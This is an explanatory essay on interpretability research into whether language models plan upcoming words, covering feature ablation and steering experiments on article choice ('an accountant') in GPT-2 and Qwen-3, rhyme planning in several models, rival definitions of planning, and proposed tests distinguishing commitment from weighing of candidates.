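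Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, a model that learns to reproduce an MLP's output using a much larger set of features, most of which are zero on any given input. Ideally, each feature responds to only one concept. The transcoders for Qwen-3 have 163,840 features in each layer. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens whose logits it raises, so a label such as "accountant" is an interpretation and can be wrong. A feature circuit shows which features contribute to one prediction and how strongly each one affects the others.

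A circuit suggests which features matter, and researchers test this by intervening. They can ablate a feature (set it to zero), or steer the model by strengthening a feature or adding a pattern of activations. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy some activations from one run into the other. If the output changes in the expected way, the model was probably using the information they changed.

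### A neuron that promotes "an"

An early study of this kind, from 2023, used GPT-2 Large, a model released in 2019. The researchers struggled to find a prompt that made "an" the most probable next token, and they gave up on the smallest version of GPT-2. The prompt that worked was "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64%. Without the sentence about the pear, it predicted other continuations, such as "picked up".

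Changing "apple" to "lemon" made the model favor "a". The researchers then copied activations from the apple run into the lemon run, one part of the network at a time. Copying a single neuron in the MLP of layer 31 restored 50% of the lost difference between the logits of "an" and "a". Copying the whole MLP restored 49%, so its other neurons added nothing overall. The neuron's output weights closely match the network's embedding for "an", so it raises the logit of "an" when active. In about 10 million tokens of varied text, the more active this neuron was, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction.

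This neuron represents the article, but it is little evidence of how the network chose it. The network needs some way to raise the logit of "an" at the end, whether it weighs many nouns or has learned a direct association. The patching results suggest that information about the apple reaches the word "picked" around layer 26, a few layers before the neuron. But "apple" is already in the prompt, so the network could link it to "an" without representing "apple" as the word after the article.

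The study also found that GPT-2 Large made "an" its top prediction only about 1,500 times in this text, although the word occurred 12,000 times. This gap doesn't establish that the model's probabilities for "an" were too low, because the count includes only contexts where "an" was the most probable token, which are those where greedy choice would print it. If a perfectly calibrated model gave "an" 0.40 and "a" 0.50 in many contexts, "an" would never be its top prediction there, even though it would follow 40% of the time.

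### From "accountant" to "an" in Qwen-3

The accountant sentence avoids one weakness of the apple prompt, because its noun doesn't appear in the context. For this sentence, Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning requires that a representation of "accountant" at "is" help produce both the later word "accountant" (forward planning) and the "an" before it (backward planning).

They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each article, they measured recall, which is how often the model's top prediction was that article when the text needed it. All five models had a recall above 0.8 for "a", but recall for "an" depended heavily on model size.

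| Parameters | Recall of "an" | Active features for the intended noun, in cases needing "an" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | zero, since they always chose "a" | very few |
| 4 and 8 billion | intermediate, rising with size | many when the article was right, far fewer when it was wrong |
| 14 billion | above 0.8 | many in both cases |

These models had been trained to follow instructions. The corresponding base models with 1.7 billion or more parameters did slightly better on "an", perhaps because completing such sentences resembles their original training.

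In the 14-billion-parameter model, the circuit for the accountant sentence contains features related to accountants and accounting. These activate features that raise the logit of "accountant", which in turn activate features that raise the logit of "an". The accountant features also respond to the word "accountant" in ordinary text, so they aren't specific to planning.

To test many sentences, Hanna and Ameisen used an automatic rule to find such features. They counted a feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either it raised the logit of the intended noun (or its first letters) or the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that most activated the feature. They set these features to zero where the model had chosen the correct article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

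Zeroing the features lowered the probability of the correct article, and multiplying them raised it sharply, but almost only for nouns that take "an". Multiplying also helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these models seem to have a similar mechanism that often isn't active enough. Multiplying the same number of random features didn't help, although zeroing them occasionally did some harm.

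Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the noun matters more when it has to outweigh the model's general bias toward "a". A simple calculation supports this. Suppose the intended noun has a probability of 0.60, the other words that take "a" total 0.34, and the other words that take "an" total 0.06. If the intended noun takes "an", deleting it and rescaling the rest lowers the probability of "an" from 0.66 to 0.15. If it takes "a", deleting it lowers the probability of "a" only from 0.94 to 0.85. Deleting the noun could therefore have a large effect in only one of the two cases, even if the model represents both nouns equally well.

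A feature for "accountant" could also raise the logit of "an" directly, if its output resembled the embedding of "an". To check this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features but froze all the others at their original values. Zeroing the noun features then did less harm, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the correct article about as often as it raised it. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features, as in the circuit, where the noun features activate features for the article.

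This is strong evidence of represented lookahead. It is much stronger than the probability of "an" alone, because a lookup table of article frequencies has no noun features to remove. It is less complete as evidence of planning, because the interventions on these sentences measured only the probability of the article. That tests the backward condition, but not whether removing the features at "is" also makes "accountant" less likely after a fixed "an".

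An appendix to Hanna and Ameisen's paper gives some support for the forward condition. They strengthened the same kinds of features while the models continued unrelated children's stories. The models often produced the corresponding noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" directly before it. They take this as more evidence that noun features don't promote the article by themselves. A story can just as well mention "the accountant" or "her accountant", so the missing articles aren't errors. But noun features may promote "a" or "an" mainly where the context already calls for an indefinite article.

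The two smallest models never chose "an", but they still produced the intended noun with moderate accuracy when the researchers supplied the correct article. As with the number of dogs, the models could work out the answer without using it to choose the preceding word.

### Is "an accountant" one stored phrase?

The model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case the noun features could activate "an" as its first piece. The circuit alone doesn't rule this out. Hanna and Ameisen reply by pointing to the model's choice between "is" and "are" before a number that it has to calculate.

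The internal results for that task are similar to those for the articles. When the answer was 1, the models often had features for the number that activated features for "is". Zeroing the number features generally made "is" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. Features for larger numbers were less common, and the researchers don't know whether the models lack them or the transcoders fail to capture them.

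Even so, the network could store common phrases such as "an accountant" and calculate the article in other cases. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn planning piecemeal, with different mechanisms for different tasks. A more direct test would use contexts in which an adjective must come between the article and the noun. If the model represents "accountant" but gives "certified" a high probability of coming first, the noun should not make "an" more likely.

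In Chinese, a measure word goes between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and the correct one depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen weakened the noun features in one sentence and inserted those from another. They tried all combinations of ten sentences, and the models switched to the other sentence's measure word in 20% to 52% of cases. Larger models generally switched more often. General damage to the network could explain why a model chose a wrong measure word, but not why it so often chose the one that suits the inserted noun. However, ten sentences is a small sample, and some of the pairs of measure word and noun could also be stored phrases.

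The same approach mostly failed in Spanish, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. Recall of "la" never exceeded 0.6, the models had few features for the upcoming noun, and changing those features had little effect. Success with English articles therefore doesn't imply a general ability to plan the next word.

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method and found effects on English articles in models with as few as one billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over questions whose answer was "eye", did the same for questions whose answer was "heart", and took the difference. Adding 1.5 times this difference to the activations at the end of another question about an eye made the model answer "heart" more often, and use "a" more often and "an" less often. The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models they tested.

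This is less specific than the work with features, because every pair contained one noun that takes "a" and one that takes "an". The difference may therefore include a separate preference for one article as well as the noun. A pattern for "elephant" made by comparison with "owl" would mostly avoid this problem, because both take "an". If adding that pattern to a question about a whale also raised the probability of "an", that would be much stronger evidence that the noun caused the change.

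### Several rhymes at once

The noun usually comes within a word or two of the article, which leaves little room for planning. A rhyming couplet allows a test of planning over a longer span, because a model could choose the last word of the second line before writing any of that line. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. In the company's example, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

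*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active in that experiment at the end of the first line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead, and the earlier words also changed, since "like a starving" would not lead naturally to "habit". They could also insert a word that didn't rhyme, such as "green", and the model produced it.

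So the model represented at least two candidates at once. This counts against the idea that it considered only one word, but it doesn't show that it weighed them. A committed model could also contain traces of a rejected candidate and use it once the preferred word is suppressed. One could test this by suppressing "habit" and leaving "rabbit" alone. The probabilities of the words leading up to the rhyme should change if the model weighs both candidates, and stay the same if it has committed to "rabbit".

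Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3. For most couplets, the models showed little sign of a planned ending when they began the second line. Near the end of that line, certain features made the network attend to the end of the first line, retrieve the sounds of its last word and produce a rhyme. In the larger models, replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme to the new sound about 40% of the time, so the forward condition held to some extent.

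To test the backward condition, they removed the last word from each new line and from the original line, then let the model finish both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often for both lines, so the changed words before the rhyme didn't seem to suit it any better than the original ones. The 14-billion-parameter model did sometimes have a feature for a specific word, such as "night", shortly before writing "in the night". When they strengthened features like this in ordinary stories, the model wrote coherent text that adapted to the word in at most 10% of cases.

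Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion for all their models, including Qwen-3. They steered the model towards a different rhyme by adding an average difference between two rhyme families, such as lines ending in "-ick" and lines ending in "-ain". Then they showed the model only the steered second line without its last word, so it had no first line to rhyme with. The model still tended to complete the line with the new rhyme, about as often as it completed unsteered lines with their original rhyme.

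Maar and colleagues' test is the better one of whether the wording suits the rhyme, because without steering or the first line, only the remaining words can favor the rhyme. In Hanna and Ameisen's comparison, steering could produce the new rhyme on its own and hide a difference between the two lines. However, Maar and colleagues mostly changed rhyme families, so their result shows that models prepare for a sound such as "-ight", which a model could do without having chosen a particular word.

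### Where the information is and whether the model uses it

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examine where this preparation takes place. They trained probes to read the coming rhyme word from a model's internal states at different points in the text. In the largest models of three families, the probes did much better at the line break than at the words after it. On ordinary text, similar probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

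They then patched activations between prompts with different rhyme words, such as a first line ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word changed the rhyme in the early layers but did so much less after about layer 30. From there, patching the line break worked, and at its peak it produced the other rhyme in 63% of completions (95% interval 48% to 78%). Five attention heads that carry information from the rhyme word to the line break accounted for most of this effect.

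None of the other models tested, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, showed a clear effect at the line break, although probes could decode the rhyme there in those two. These models kept using the rhyme word in the first line while they wrote the second. The patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, but a separate steering experiment on the three largest models supported the same conclusion.

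The other models may still prepare before they write the second line. Maar and colleagues could change its wording by steering at the last word of the first line, so that word may have the same role as the line break in Gemma-3-27B. The result does show how misleading a probe can be. Hanna and Ameisen found something similar when a model had to continue a story with a new animal. Probes could often identify the animal before the model wrote its sentence, but replacing the activations at that point with those from another story produced the other story's animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

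### A rival definition of planning

Nainani and colleagues use a stricter definition of planning than Hanna and Ameisen. A feature must promote a particular future token, and suppressing the feature must change the next token, change at least one token between the next token and the future one, and remove the future token from the text. If the feature affects the future token only immediately before the model writes it, they call this improvisation.

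Taken literally, this definition excludes the main case discussed here. If the next token is "an" and the future token is "accountant", there are no tokens in between that could change. Nainani and colleagues say their criteria work at any distance of at least one token, but the second requirement can't hold when the two tokens are adjacent. Under this definition, "an experienced accountant" could count as planning but "an accountant" could not, even if the same feature caused both. Hanna and Ameisen's definition seems more useful for studying "a" and "an".

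Requiring the future token to disappear creates another problem. Suppose suppressing the accountant features changes "an" to "a", and the model then writes "a bookkeeper". The noun may have disappeared only because the article changed. If the model instead writes "a certified accountant", the noun is still there and the result fails the test, even though the features influenced the article.

The stricter test does help with longer texts. When Gemma-2-2B completed the couplet about the carrot with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", Nainani and colleagues found no feature that met their definition of planning. The features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last word, and seemed to combine sounds with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". A small model can therefore write a good rhyme without planning it.

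On 60 simple programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version had solved, their method classified the model's behavior as planning in 13, improvisation in 11 and neither in 36. In one example, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. A feature for the later "1", which selects that element, was already active when the model produced a comma. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program no longer sorted the list correctly.

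### A weighted vote would also contain "accountant"

If a feature for "accountant" raises the probability of "an", the base rate of "an" can't be the full explanation, and a direct association between "financial records" and "an" is unlikely to be. But this doesn't show that the model has settled on "accountant". A network that weighs every likely continuation would also represent "accountant", and removing that representation would lower the probability of "an" more than removing any other noun's, because "accountant" is the most likely noun.

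Suppose researchers could delete one continuation from the network's calculation in the worked example, and the network rescaled the probabilities of the others to add up to 1. The probability of "an" would then be as follows.

| Deleted continuation | Full weighing | One candidate with limited confidence | Commitment to "accountant" as the next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.56 | near 1 |
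| "an accountant" | 0.20 | 0.12 | depends on what replaces it |
| "an auditor" | 0.57 | 0.56 | near 1 |
| "a bookkeeper" | 0.77 | 0.56 | near 1 |

Deleting the favorite, roughly as Hanna and Ameisen did, does little to distinguish the hypotheses. Full weighing and the single candidate both predict a large drop in the probability of "an", and a committed network would probably show one too if it switched to "bookkeeper" or fell back on the base rate.

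Deleting "bookkeeper" is a far more informative test than deleting "auditor". If the network computes the probability of "an" from all its candidate nouns, deleting "bookkeeper" removes 0.22 from the side of "a", and the probability of "an" rises from 0.60 to 0.60/0.78, or 0.77. If the network uses only "accountant", the probability should not change. Deleting "auditor" would lower the probability of "an" by only 0.03 because "auditor" has so little probability.

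Real features can't be deleted so cleanly. A general accounting feature probably supports "accountant", "auditor" and "bookkeeper", so zeroing it would remove some of the support for all three. One check is to supply "an" and compare the odds of "accountant" against "auditor" as the next word. If they are no longer 25 to 4, the intervention has affected more than "a bookkeeper".

Researchers could also compare how active the features for different nouns are. Under full weighing, features for likelier nouns should have more influence, and this influence should change as the context makes one noun more or less likely. Activations are not probabilities, so a feature for a noun with a probability of 0.50 need not be exactly twice as active as one for a noun with 0.25. Descriptions that don't name the candidate nouns would suit this test better than the two bags of fruit, where features for apples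 and oranges may be active because the prompt mentions them. Even then, activity in a rival noun's feature alone wouldn't rule out commitment, since later layers might not use it.

Another test is whether "accountant" still appears after a supplied "a" more often than the 27% that ordinary conditioning predicts. The finished text can't show whether the earlier representation influenced the noun, because the next forward pass can work out the noun again. Researchers could instead zero the accountant features only at "is", supply "a", and see whether "accountant" becomes less common in the rest of the phrase. If it does, the earlier representation was still influencing the noun. This would distinguish a lasting representation from one that the network computes again, but it wouldn't prove commitment, because the weights of several candidates could carry over in the same way. Hanna and Ameisen's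 experiment with the wrong article didn't include this step.

### Partial evidence about rival words

None of these studies reports the full set of measurements. Hanna and Ameisen used an automatic rule to search only for features related to the intended noun, so their main results don't show how active the features for "auditor" or "bookkeeper" were, or whether removing them would have changed the article.

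In one experiment, Maar and colleagues used a first line ending in "tight" and tried to steer two models towards either "light" or "night", which belong to the same rhyme family. This changed the probability of the target word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, less than when they changed the whole rhyme family. If the models had already settled on one word, replacing it should have had a larger effect. The result fits models that prepare for a rhyme and choose the exact word later, but the steering patterns may just have been poor, because the researchers had only a handful of suitable prompts for making them.

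Nainani and colleagues found what they call competing plans in the base version of Gemma-2-2B. The task was to write a formula for tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The model wrote an incorrect formula with a minus sign, but it had features for a "2" that appears in the correct formula as well as features for the minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula.

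The case suggests that a second option can remain available while a model follows another. It is weaker evidence of two complete plans, because the incorrect formula, 1 + 2(n − 1), also contains a "2", so the features for that number could have belonged to either formula. Suppressing the option the model had chosen is also as ambiguous as suppressing "rabbit", since a model that had committed to one option but had a fallback would behave the same way.

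The "bookkeeper" test looks feasible with existing tools. Hanna and Ameisen have published their code and data, transcoders for Qwen-3 are available up to 14 billion parameters, and their experiments can run on a single large GPU. Researchers would need contexts with two likely nouns that take different articles, and would have to find features specific to the less likely noun. Maar and colleagues' neutral questions provide some of these contexts.
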